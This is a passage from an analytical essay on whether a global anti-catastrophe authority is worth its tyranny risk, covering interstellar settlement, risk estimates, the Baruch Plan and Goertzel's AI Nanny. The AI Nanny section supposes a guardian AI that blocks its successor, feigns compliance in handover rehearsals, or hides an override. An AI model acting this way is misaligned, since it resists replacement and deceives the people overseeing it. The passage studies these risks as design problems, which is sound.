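If the authority can travel to other stars, other people probably can too. Emigrants beyond its control could rebuild every technology it had banned. The nearest star after the Sun is just over four light years away, so a report and reply would take more than eight years. For a settlement 50 light years away, the exchange would take a century, and across the Milky Way it could take 200,000 years.

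Ćirković considers space settlement the strongest protection against nearly every large catastrophe, partly because people could test risky technologies far from everyone else. Distance would help against plagues and nuclear war, which are unlikely to spread between stars.

JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, is more worried about dangers that could spread between stars. One is a self-replicating spacecraft that attacks inhabited systems. Another is *vacuum decay*, in which space would collapse into a more stable state, and the collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible, but JordanStone guesses there is a 50 per cent chance that it is.

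More settlements mean more chances for somebody to start such a disaster. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, JordanStone's follow-up essay, quotes Ord's observation that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. For the galaxy to have an even chance of surviving one century, each system's risk would have to be below about 7 in a trillion. These figures assume that the disasters are possible and that the settlements act independently. JordanStone puts the probability that any such danger is real and could destroy a galactic civilization at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

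### Forbid, copy or let go

The authority could forbid people to leave, and large launches would be hard to hide while most industry was on Earth. But in the Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to all other galaxies. One minute's output divided among 100 billion stars would give each craft about as much energy as the world now uses in three hours.

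A slower ship would need much less energy, but the authority might be able to overtake it, as JordanStone points out. For example, a ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take over 400 years to reach the nearest star. Police who left 300 years later at half the speed of light would get there first.

A permanent ban would give up almost everything humanity might achieve beyond the solar system, and would eventually leave people under a dying Sun. The follow-up essay suggests that machines could bring back energy and materials while people stayed at home, perhaps in virtual worlds. JordanStone proposes banning interstellar travel only until someone works out how to govern a galaxy. A galactic government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every way to cause a catastrophe, and be able to see and stop anyone who tried. JordanStone says some of these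 requirements "basically describe God", so the temporary ban might last a very long time.

The second policy is to send a copy of the authority with every expedition. Finnveden and colleagues think that copies with stable values could stay faithful without contact, and that any two that later disagreed could settle the matter by a procedure fixed before they left. But no copy could wait thousands of years for advice about a new weapon. Each would have to interpret the mandate alone, and they might rule differently, as the keeper's copies did about the brain implants.

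Suppose each copy has only a 1 per cent chance of failing over a million years, and the copies fail independently.

| Number of copies | At least one still works | All still work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | Practically certain | 90% |
| 100 | Practically certain | 37% |
| 1,000 | Practically certain | 0.004% |

With more copies, the authority is almost certain to survive somewhere but much less likely to succeed everywhere. That would be a good tradeoff against a plague, which would destroy only one settlement if the authority there failed, but a terrible one against vacuum decay, which could spread to the others. The copies might not be independent, though. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* notes that identical programs would make the chance of a disaster very close to either 0 or 1. It also discusses sending them updates from a central location, but that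 location would be a single point of failure.

The last policy is to let settlers govern themselves. If they could challenge the authority, it would no longer be a singleton. One compromise, discussed in the follow-up essay, is to limit how many stars any one group may own, so that no group has enough energy for the most dangerous experiments. A more powerful enforcer or an alliance of settlements would uphold the limit. But groups might pool their energy, the enforcer might become corrupt, and among billions of settlements some would probably break the agreement. The essay's most hopeful idea is that advanced civilizations may come to agree on morality, at least enough to avoid destroying the galaxy. This is only a hope, since nobody has observed an advanced civilization on another planet.

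### If defence is easier than attack

The authority's power over distant settlements would also depend on *defence dominance*, a condition in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. If star systems were defence-dominant, the authority could not retake one from rebels, even if they were openly making banned weapons. The rebels could not conquer the authority either. MacAskill infers in the Forethought essay that whoever first acquired the stars might keep them indefinitely, which would give the authority a strong reason to get there first. If attack were easier, the authority could enforce its bans from far away, but a settlement could also destroy the authority, and both sides might be tempted to strike first.

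The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the most detailed case for defence in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He considers a war between two equally advanced civilizations that each control a whole galaxy and are 2.5 million light years apart. He warns that he is not a physicist and assumes that nobody can travel faster than light.

Rob Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, explains the three weapons in Millidge's analysis. Lasers would arrive without warning, but attackers would be aiming at where targets had been millions of years earlier, so defenders could survive by keeping their habitats moving at random. High-speed projectiles could steer, but at 90 per cent of the speed of light they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch. Defenders could use that time to nudge them off course, which would take far less effort than launching them. Invasion ships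 would have to slow down, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years. In a passage included in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge writes that the ships would also have to carry their own braking fuel.

Much of this advantage depends on distance, but neighbouring stars are about 600,000 times closer together than the two galaxies. A projectile from the nearest star at 90 per cent of the speed of light would give less than six months' warning. The sides might also be unequal. Millidge thinks a young civilization could be highly vulnerable to a first strike, so an authority with many systems could probably crush a new settlement if it acted early. But a settlement 50 light years away would have at least a century after starting work on a banned weapon before the authority's first strike could reach it.

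JordanStone predicted in the 2025 essay that attack would beat defence at the limits of technology, because destructive power has always exceeded defensive power, but leans towards defence in the follow-up. Even very strong defences might not help against vacuum decay, though. If rebels could cause it, defence's advantage over attack would protect them from the only force that might have stopped them.

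### Limits no design removes

The authority could meet an alien civilization stronger than itself. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the best models imply that humanity will probably not see another civilization for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to aliens. Wiblin adds that a hostile civilization controlling a nearby galaxy could probably have destroyed the Earth already. Aliens are therefore a small worry if the authority only needs to last a million years on Earth, but a serious one if it means to spread through space for billions. If defenders had the advantage over attackers, it might keep its territory even against stronger neighbours. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe should put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. An authority that controlled all of those would never meet another alien civilization.

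Some physical events may also be impossible for anyone to survive. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) uses the term *universal inevitable threat* for anything that would eliminate every possible agency, whatever that agency did. Its candidates include natural vacuum decay and the "Big Rip", in which the expansion of the universe tears all matter apart. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own existence, and the essay concludes that such a singleton is probably impossible. This conclusion matters less if the definition covers only threats from other agents.

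Even without such an event, the authority would eventually run out of usable energy. Its computers and inspectors would need energy, and the stars will burn out. It could store fuel and use it slowly, but a finite store cannot support even the smallest authority forever.

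## Whether the authority would be a greater danger than those it prevents

An authority that lasted until its fuel ran out would be a success only if it were good. Doubling its lifespan would double the good it did if it kept to a decent mandate, but would double the harm if a tyrant controlled it.

Most methods of making a good authority last would also work for a bad one. According to 80,000 Hours, three forces have ended totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home and the difficulty of passing on power. The authority's founders would have honest reasons to remove all three. They would disarm rival states to prevent war, watch everyone to catch bomb-makers, and settle the succession (or give the mandate to machines) so that inspections never lapsed. If the authority then went bad, none of the three would be left to end it.

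### Lasting dystopias

The authority could go bad permanently by becoming a stable totalitarian regime, one with total control that nothing can end. Unlike other autocracies, totalitarian regimes force the entire population into complete subservience to the state. Even short-lived ones have done enormous harm. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years.

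Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes a wider class of disasters that he calls *unrecoverable dystopias*. In these, civilization survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value. He counts them as existential catastrophes, along with extinction and a collapse from which civilization never recovers. He divides them into three kinds, according to how many of the people living in them want them:

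- In an *enforced dystopia*, some people want the system and impose it on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- In an *undesired dystopia*, nobody wants the system, but nobody can change it.
- In a *desired dystopia*, most people want the system, although it has lost most of what would make the future valuable.

The authority could produce an enforced, undesired or desired dystopia. A dictator who captured it would create an enforced dystopia. If its machines kept enforcing a ban that had stopped all useful science, and no official could repeal it, the dystopia would be undesired. If its rulers designed later generations to approve of a worthless way of life, the dystopia would be desired. Estimates of the risk of totalitarianism mainly cover the enforced kind, so they leave out part of the danger.

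### What the estimates rest on

The best-known estimate is from Caplan's 2008 chapter, which he quotes in a post on Econlib. He gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also estimated how this chance would change under various conditions, in a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
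|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and people stay free to reproduce as they choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan admits that the answer involves "guesswork", and he doesn't calculate these figures from anything. But they show that his overall estimate depends on how many countries there are. He thinks totalitarianism is 250 times as likely in a world with one country as in a world that keeps at least its present number.

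Creating an authority would not necessarily multiply the risk by 250, because the 25 per cent includes cases in which a totalitarian state conquers all other countries. An authority founded by treaty might be safer than one created by conquest. It might also leave existing countries in place, in which case it is unclear which of Caplan's figures applies.

80,000 Hours estimates a chance of about 0.3 per cent that somebody establishes permanent rule in roughly the next century. This is the product of three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes such rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody tries to use that technology, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. The last guess is low partly because the organisation expects the rest of the world to resist.

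The two estimates are close when compared over the same period. A risk of 0.3 per cent per century adds up to about 3 per cent over a thousand years, compared with Caplan's 5. But their agreement is only weak support for either, since neither rests on data about world governments. If each of the three guesses behind the 0.3 per cent estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the risk per century could be anywhere from 0.04 to 2.5 per cent. Althaus, who co-wrote the essay on malevolent leaders, reported that the 80,000 Hours article put the chance at about 1 in 30,000. The article now gives 1 in 330, and 80,000 Hours says it has revised the text in response to feedback. Althaus's own estimate was considerably higher, though it was for a regime that controls only a non-trivial part of humanity's future, and he said he hadn't thought much about it.

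### The break-even point

Even a fairly high risk of tyranny might be worth accepting if the authority reduced the risk of extinction enough. Suppose the chance of extinction over the whole future is 20 per cent without the authority and 2 per cent with it. Suppose also that a good future is worth 100, a bad regime that nobody can ever remove is worth 10, and extinction is worth 0. Let *q* be the chance that the authority turns into such a regime, and assume for now that no such regime can arise without the authority.

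Without the authority, the expected value of the future is 80. With it, there is a 2 per cent chance of extinction, a chance *q* of the bad regime, and a good future otherwise. The expected value is then

100 × (0.98 − *q*) + 10*q* = 98 − 90*q*

This is more than 80 if *q* is below 20 per cent. If the regime is as bad as a good future is good, its value is −100, the expected value is 98 − 200*q*, and *q* has to be below 9 per cent. In general, if the regime is worth a fraction *b* of a good future, the authority is worth having when

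*q* < (reduction in extinction risk) / (1 − *b*)

| Value of the bad regime | Highest acceptable *q* if extinction risk falls from 20% to 2% | Highest acceptable *q* if extinction risk falls from 1% to 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 2% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.1% |
| 0 | 18% | 1% |
| −100 | 9% | 0.5% |
| −1,000 | 1.6% | 0.09% |

Caplan's guess of 25 per cent for a world with one country is only slightly above the limit in the main example. The 80,000 Hours figures can also be adapted to an authority that already dominates the world. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that permanent rule is possible at all. If it is, there is a 25 per cent chance each century that somebody tries to establish it, and any attempt succeeds. The chance of a permanent bad regime is then 6 per cent after one century and 11 per cent after two. It passes 20 per cent in the sixth century and approaches 25 per cent. So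 whether the authority looks worthwhile might depend on whether its founders plan for one century or ten.

The reduction in extinction risk is just as uncertain. Twenty per cent is a low figure for the whole future, given that Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six for this century alone. If the total risk of extinction were 90 per cent without the authority and 20 per cent with it, the acceptable *q* would rise to 78 per cent for a regime worth 10 and 35 per cent for one worth −100.

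On the other hand, Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns "devastation", which need not be permanent. Suppose the authority cuts the chance of devastation from 20 to 2 per cent, but only one devastation in ten leads to extinction. The authority then cuts the risk of extinction by 1.8 percentage points, and the acceptable *q* falls to 2 per cent for a regime worth 10 and 0.9 per cent for one worth −100. Deaths in the other nine cases still matter, but they count for little in a calculation dominated by the far future.

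Whether the bad regime is permanent matters even more. Suppose a good future lasts a million years. Even if the authority were certain to spend a thousand of those years under a regime as bad as ordinary years are good, the future would lose only 0.2 per cent of its value, and the authority would still be worthwhile. Caplan's estimate covers regimes that last a thousand years and then fall, so some of the futures he fears would be appalling for forty generations but leave nearly all of a long future intact. In the two-state model of capture, such a regime corresponds to slow recovery, and a permanent one to no recovery.

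### If the alternative is also dangerous

The calculation so far overstates the case against the authority, because it ignores the chance that a world without one could also end up under permanent tyranny. One state might conquer the rest, or governments might build a surveillance system in a panic. If the chance of such an outcome is *r*, the authority is worthwhile when *q* − *r* is below the limits in the table. If *r* is 5 per cent, the acceptable *q* in the main example rises from 20 to 25 per cent, or from 9 to 14 per cent if the bad regime is worth −100. If *q* is no higher than *r*, the authority is better however terrible the regime would be, provided that it reduces the risk of extinction at all.

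Bostrom gives reasons to think that *r* could be substantial. If nuclear weapons that were easy to make had destroyed a few great cities, he suggests, the public might strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter and setting up universal surveillance as fast as possible. He also thinks a society could drift into nearly total surveillance without any disaster, because cameras and software keep getting cheaper and people find them convenient. A well-intentioned project started in calm times might therefore reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making a worse project unnecessary.

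Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of such a panic, and a 40 per cent chance that a state built in a panic becomes a permanent tyranny, so *r* is 12 per cent. If the bad regime is worth 10, an authority founded calmly could then have a *q* of up to 32 per cent. The true limit would be lower, because the state built in a panic would also prevent some extinctions, which reduces the calmly founded authority's advantage.

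Bostrom adds that the risk might be worth accepting even if the authority raised it overall. He lists other possible benefits of stronger policing and global governance, including less crime, fewer wars, more trade, and more money for the world's poor. But he says "almost nothing" about the dangers, partly because he considers them well known, and leaves the overall judgement open. 80,000 Hours thinks it is a mistake to read him as an advocate of a global surveillance state. He does give a reason to compare the authority with the crises that would occur without it, rather than with present-day democracy.

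### Caplan's case for restraint

Caplan fears that alarm about catastrophes will open the way to tyranny. He tells people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". He thinks history shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, he argues, while those that waged total war on it often stopped growing and starved.

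Poverty is not a very good comparison, because a country that does too little about it can see the results and try something else, while a world that did too little about an extinction-level plague could not try again. But a world that united too hastily under the wrong government would not get a second attempt either. Since either policy could lead to an irreversible mistake, this argument favours whichever is less likely to do so.

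Caplan's warning therefore depends on his low estimate of the other dangers. After reading the volume containing his chapter, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause. He wasn't convinced that the others, including AI and nanotechnology, were more dangerous to him or his readers than air travel. A reader replied that death from AI or nanotechnology seemed orders of magnitude more likely than death from air travel, and that the end of civilization would also prevent a future of perhaps billions of years. If Caplan is right about the threats, the authority could prevent very little harm, and even a small risk of tyranny would be too high. But if the reader is right, Caplan could be wrong to oppose world government even if he is correct about its dangers.

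He doesn't treat his own scenario as an emergency either. He says he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

### Whether it would reduce extinction risk at all

Defenders of open societies and rapid technological progress make the more radical objection that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall, even apart from the misery it caused.

They argue in part that technology itself provides protection. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems might replace surveillance as a defense against engineered plagues. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, having many people inventing at once makes a weapon and its antidote more likely to arrive together. Inventing quickly also shortens any period in which the weapon exists without its antidote. A broad ban on dangerous research would delay many antidotes too.

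In a simple model, inventing many things at once helps only a little. Suppose people make a hundred inventions in random order, including one weapon and its antidote. If they make them one at a time, the weapon comes first half the time. If they make them ten at a time, the weapon and the antidote arrive in the same batch about 9 per cent of the time, so the weapon still comes first about 45 per cent of the time. Faster progress could help much more. If progress were ten times as fast, a twenty-year gap between the weapon and its antidote would shrink to two years. But two years is still far too long if anyone can make the weapon within days of reading about it, and some weapons may have no antidote.

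The rest of the case concerns how governments use power, since states have caused some of the worst man-made disasters on record. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population. An authority that kept everyone under constant surveillance would face much resistance, and its leaders might crush it by killing on a similar scale. They would also want to stay ahead of everyone they policed, so they would have reason to develop the most dangerous technologies themselves and to ban useful ones that might create rival centres of wealth. Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution could keep a nuclear arsenal to stop states from breaking out of its control.

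Critics also object to his remark that the solution "becomes trivial" with effective global governance, since the authority can prohibit destructive use. A government with the power to solve a problem doesn't necessarily solve it. National governments already have full power over their own farm and fuel subsidies, yet many still subsidize polluting activities because the recipients lobby harder than the people harmed by the pollution.

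These arguments affect the 2 per cent figure in the break-even calculation, which assumes that the authority is competent and wants to prevent extinction. If the authority's own weapons and neglect raise that figure to 10 per cent, the acceptable *q* falls from 20 to 11 per cent, or from 9 to 5 per cent for a regime worth −100. If they raise it to 20 per cent, the authority isn't worth having at any *q* above *r*.

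The objection is persuasive about neglect but less so about extinction. Even a selfish ruler would want to stop strangers from releasing a plague that could kill him, but he may have no selfish reason to end a fuel subsidy. The massacres were terrible, but they did not threaten human survival. Still, a ruler who secretly searches for new weapons could discover one that is easy to make and that nobody else would have found, and one careless employee might then release it.

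### A small permanent loss

An authority could also do more harm than good without becoming a tyranny. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a future in *Beyond Existential Risk* in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. In this example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilization at all future times by 5 per cent.

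If a good future without this government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. MacAskill and Assadi split such changes into two parts. The *existential impact* is the gain from making an existential catastrophe less likely, here +1. The *trajectory impact* is the change in how good the future is if no such catastrophe happens, here −5. A government that permanently makes the future 5 per cent less valuable is worth having only if it removes an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent.

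The argument is against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. A loss of 5 per cent is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok recommends the world government. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's shorter version of the argument, describes this as saving the world in a way that makes it worse.

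A defender of Maxipok could reply that the loss would not last, because any civilization that survives and is reasonably decent may eventually work out how to live well, so that nearly all surviving futures end up about equally good. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or might avoid the arguments that would change his mind. They also think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

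The 5 per cent loss is an assumption, and nobody knows how to measure it. A world government might even raise the value of the future by ending war. But the example illustrates a kind of loss that estimates of totalitarianism leave out, because it arises even when the authority works as planned. Adding a 5 per cent loss to the main break-even example lowers the acceptable *q* from 20 to about 15 per cent, or from 9 to about 7 per cent for a regime worth −100.

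### Who speaks for humanity

All these calculations assign one value to the future of "humanity". In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) question who gets to assign it. They respond to Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, who proposed treating humanity's survival as a matter of security, as governments treat the nation's survival.

Hobson and Corry draw on *securitisation theory*, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to the survival of something people value. If a leader says a nation must be protected, other nations can dispute the claim, but anyone who says humanity must be protected appears to speak for everyone. Hobson and Corry point out that people have used the words "humanity" and "civilization" to exclude those they called savages and to justify violence against them. They worry that existential security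 would serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", with a global security elite in charge.

They also worry about the move from countering threats to countering risks. A threat is direct and looming, such as an army at the border, and people can tell when it has gone. A risk is the mere possibility of future harm, which never goes away, so measures against risks can spread without a natural limit. They cite Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example, because in it he considers watching everyone in order to catch a few people who may not yet have done anything.

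Hobson and Corry don't estimate how likely any of this is, and the history of abuse they describe doesn't show that common dangers are imaginary. A plague that could kill billions would threaten people in every country, including those who distrust the word "humanity". Their argument is more useful as a warning about how the authority is founded. Most discussions of capture assume that the authority is sound at first and is taken over later. If a few powerful states wrote the mandate, chose the forbidden technologies and exempted their own, the authority could be unjust from its first day, and machines that faithfully carried out its mandate would keep it unjust. A realistic estimate of *q* has to include this possibility.

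### Extinction or a bad future

Bostrom, Caplan and the defenders of rapid progress disagree mainly about how dangerous technology is, how likely a world government is to become tyrannical, and whether it would prevent disasters. Better evidence could in principle bring them closer together. MacAskill and Assadi's dispute with Maxipok is also partly about facts, since it depends on whether small losses last. But two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about the authority if they rank extinction and a bad future differently.

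*Population ethics*, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist, contains several such rankings. Suppose the authority becomes a permanent regime under which a trillion people live one after another. Their lives could be drab but slightly better than never having existed, or miserable and worse than never having existed.

| View | Drab regime compared with extinction | Miserable regime compared with extinction |
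|---|---|---|
| *Total view*: add up everyone's wellbeing | Better | Worse |
| *Average view*: take the average over everyone who ever lives | Worse, if the lives are below the average so far | Worse |
| *Critical-level view*: a life adds value only above some positive level | Worse, if the lives are far enough below that level | Worse |
| *Asymmetry*: creating a miserable person is bad, but creating a happy one is not good | Better, because extinction kills people | Much worse |

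On the total view, a drab regime could even be better than a free and happy world if its population were large enough. It can be worse than extinction on the average view, even if every life in it is worth living. If about 100 billion people have lived so far with an average wellbeing of 10, and a trillion more live at a level of 2, the average falls to 2.7, whereas extinction would have left it at 10.

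All four views rank the miserable regime below extinction, but they differ greatly on how far below. On the asymmetry, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the loss of future happy people doesn't count. Suppose extinction would kill eight billion people, and each death is as bad as one miserable life under the regime. Cutting the risk of extinction by 18 percentage points then saves 1.44 billion lives on average. The regime would produce a trillion miserable lives, so the authority is worth creating only if *q* is below about 0.14 per cent. If two people both put the chance of a miserable regime at 2 per cent, the one who held this view would reject an authority that a supporter of the total view might accept.

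Some philosophers think there is a limit to how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion people who are free, healthy and wonderfully happy, and note that many would think it has a large share of the value of the best possible future. Badness seems to have no similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. About 10²² star systems are within humanity's reach, and if somebody devoted all of them to misery, the result would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. On this view, even a one in 10²² chance of such an outcome would make human survival bad in expectation, so an authority that prevented extinction would do harm in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a difficulty for the view.

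## Designs meant to keep the authority limited and correctable

People who disagree about whether extinction is worse than a bad future can still agree that the authority should be as unlikely as possible to become a bad regime that nobody can remove. The oldest proposal for this is to give the authority only one job.

### A narrow mandate: the Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the US representative Bernard Baruch asked a new United Nations commission to create an International Atomic Development Authority. In his speech, published in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the authority own or manage every nuclear activity that might endanger world security, starting with raw uranium. The authority would license and inspect all other nuclear work, and otherwise interfere as little as possible with each country's economy.

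This arrangement would have made cheating easy to recognize. If a treaty bans only bombs, inspectors have to work out what a uranium enrichment plant is for. Under Baruch's plan, a country would break the rules just by having such a plant, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, explains.

Baruch also wanted swift, certain punishment that no great power could veto in the UN Security Council. He warned that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the authority's plants.

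He based the plan on a State Department document, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that its drafters wanted to spread the plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would have all of them on its soil if the authority broke down. But more plants are harder to guard. If each of twenty plants had a 1 in 1,000 chance of seizure per year, somebody would seize one about every fifty years.

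The Baruch Plan failed within months. It would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the Americans had given up almost anything. They could then have taken the information and walked away, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Moscow thought vital to its security. Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

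Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think it could have succeeded only under very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

The fight over the veto probably did not matter. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, noted that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the UN approved. The authority itself would have had no army capable of punishing a great power. Giving it one would have solved that problem, but anyone who later took control of the authority would also have controlled its army.

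The authority's mandate might also have expanded. Baruch hoped that success with atomic weapons would lead to control of other weapons and eventually the end of war. He also wanted the authority to keep revising the line between safe and dangerous work as science advanced. This was sensible, but it would let officials decide how much they control, and they may be tempted to keep adding to it.

A narrow mandate also works much better for uranium than it would for weapons made from cheap materials. In Bostrom's scenario where nuclear bombs are easy to make, the ingredients are metal, glass and a battery, so an authority that owned all the dangerous materials would own much of the economy.

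Governments eventually settled for a weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which helps with civilian nuclear power and inspects facilities but cannot coerce states. The blogger Signore Galilei suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Partial enforcement may be enough for nuclear weapons, which several states have now held for decades without using them in war, but it would not be enough for a pathogen that could do its damage after a single release.

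### An expiry date: the AI Nanny

If the founders cannot keep the mandate narrow, they could make it short. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggests this in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His *AI Nanny* would be an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would keep dangerous technology in check while people worked out how to create a much more powerful AI safely. Among the goals he would build into it are:

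- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals or rapidly changing its intelligence
- a mandate to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
- a mandate to listen to thoughtful people who believe it has misread its goals
- a mandate to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

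Goertzel describes the figure of 200 years as somewhat arbitrary. Such a deadline would leave much less time for things to go wrong. If the guardian had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling into the wrong hands, the chance of this happening would be 18 per cent within 200 years, 63 per cent within a thousand years and almost 100 per cent within ten thousand.

But the deadline limits only the risk from the guardian, which has to hand over power to something when its term ends. In Goertzel's proposal, the successor would be more capable than the guardian, and he sets no end date for its rule.

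The goals could also conflict when the deadline arrives. The successor has to be more intelligent than the guardian, so it is the kind of technology that could threaten the guardian's other goals. The guardian might therefore block the research that would allow it to leave. And if most people had grown to like the guardian, they might oppose its departure, and it would then have conflicting instructions about whether to go.

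Goertzel suggests relaunching the guardian for another couple of centuries if nobody has solved the hard problems after 200 years. That is reasonable, but repeated renewals could make a temporary authority last a very long time. If renewal were 90 per cent likely each time, the guardian would last ten terms on average, or 2,000 years. A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would hold back superintelligence "eternally".

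The most serious difficulty is that people must trust the guardian to leave without yet having a way to force it out. Goertzel argues that greed for power is a feature of human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals would have no reason to adopt selfish ones. He accepts that it might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of listening to people who think it has misinterpreted them, and he offers no remedy if somebody discovers a fatal flaw soon after launch. Its developers might also build in a secret override, though he thinks an open, international project would make this less likely. He adds that the developers would have a reason not to build one, because anyone who suspected it existed might torture them for the password.

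Rehearsing the handover of power might help somewhat. The founders could require the guardian to give up a small region for a year every decade and then take it back. But a guardian that meant to keep control of the world could pass every rehearsal, because it would lose little by giving up a region for a year. A machine also lacks a Roman dictator's incentive to leave office, which came from knowing that he would have to live among his fellow citizens after his term.

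GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* summarizes a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that building a safe guardian would mean solving most or all of the problems of building a superintelligence with reliably good goals. If so, the guardian would come too late to give people more time to solve them. Goertzel thinks the harder problem is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it radically rewrites itself, and his guardian would not rewrite itself that way. He may be right that the guardian is easier to build. But it would still control the world for two centuries, so its builders would need to be almost as careful as those of a superintelligence.

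### Divided power

Both of these proposals leave power in one place, but the political theorist Deudney would divide it. He thinks a world system could be stable if states restrained one another's weapons.

In a passage quoted by the reader's blog To Prove Nothing (2008), Deudney argues that insecurity comes from a lack of restraint on violent power. This makes both anarchy and hierarchy unsafe, since nothing stops states from attacking each other under the first or restrains the single ruler under the second. In *Bounding Power*, he argues that security requires avoiding both, and that modern weapons have expanded the area where this is necessary to the whole world. He therefore favours a world government whose parts restrain one another.

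He calls this third arrangement *negarchy*, and his historical example in *The Philadelphian system* (2009) is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The member states had their own governments and militias, and the federal government had separate branches that could block one another. The states did not simply obey the centre, but they were also not independent powers that might go to war at any time.

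A world authority would be harder to capture if its powers were divided. One body might run the inspectors, another the armed forces and a third the courts, while the regions kept enough force to resist all three. The head of surveillance could not arrest the governing council, because he would command no soldiers. Even if he won over the soldiers, he would still have to defeat the regions' forces.

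The example also shows how such an arrangement can fail. The Union lasted 74 years, far less than the average empire, and ended in a civil war in which the breakaway states used the forces that were supposed to protect everyone from despotism. Until then, the limits on the centre had also protected slavery in the South. One case is weak evidence of how long other negarchies would last, but even one civil war would be too many for an authority that suppresses weapons of mass destruction. Regions strong enough to resist a tyrant could also refuse to admit the authority's inspectors.

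It might help to divide some powers but not others. A laboratory that is making a plague needs to be closed quickly, so a single inspector might be allowed to close it for a week. Extending the list of forbidden research or arresting a member of the council can usually wait, so these decisions could require several bodies to agree.

### How many bodies should have to agree

A rule that makes harmful changes difficult also makes necessary ones difficult. Suppose five independent bodies must all agree to amend the authority's charter, and each approves a harmful change with probability 0.2 and a necessary one with probability 0.9. The harmful change passes with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent, and the necessary one with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

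Those are good odds for a single vote, but people can keep trying. After a thousand attempts, the chance that at least one harmful change has passed is

1 − (1 − 0.00032)^1,000 ≈ 27%

At one attempt a year, that takes a thousand years.

| Approvals needed | Harmful change passes | Needed change passes | At least one harmful change in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 90% | Practically certain |
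| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99% | Practically certain |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% | 27% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.00001% | 35% | 0.01% |

Supporters of a needed change can also try again, and with five bodies they have a 93 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts. Strict rules therefore do relatively little harm when there is time to vote again. But there may not be time if each attempt takes ten years and the change is a ban on a new way of making pathogens.

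All this assumes that the five bodies decide independently, and they often would not. They might rely on the same briefing or the same AI adviser. One political movement might control them all, or they might all panic after the same attack. Suppose that on each proposal there is a chance *s* that some shared influence makes all five vote as one body. The harmful change then passes with probability

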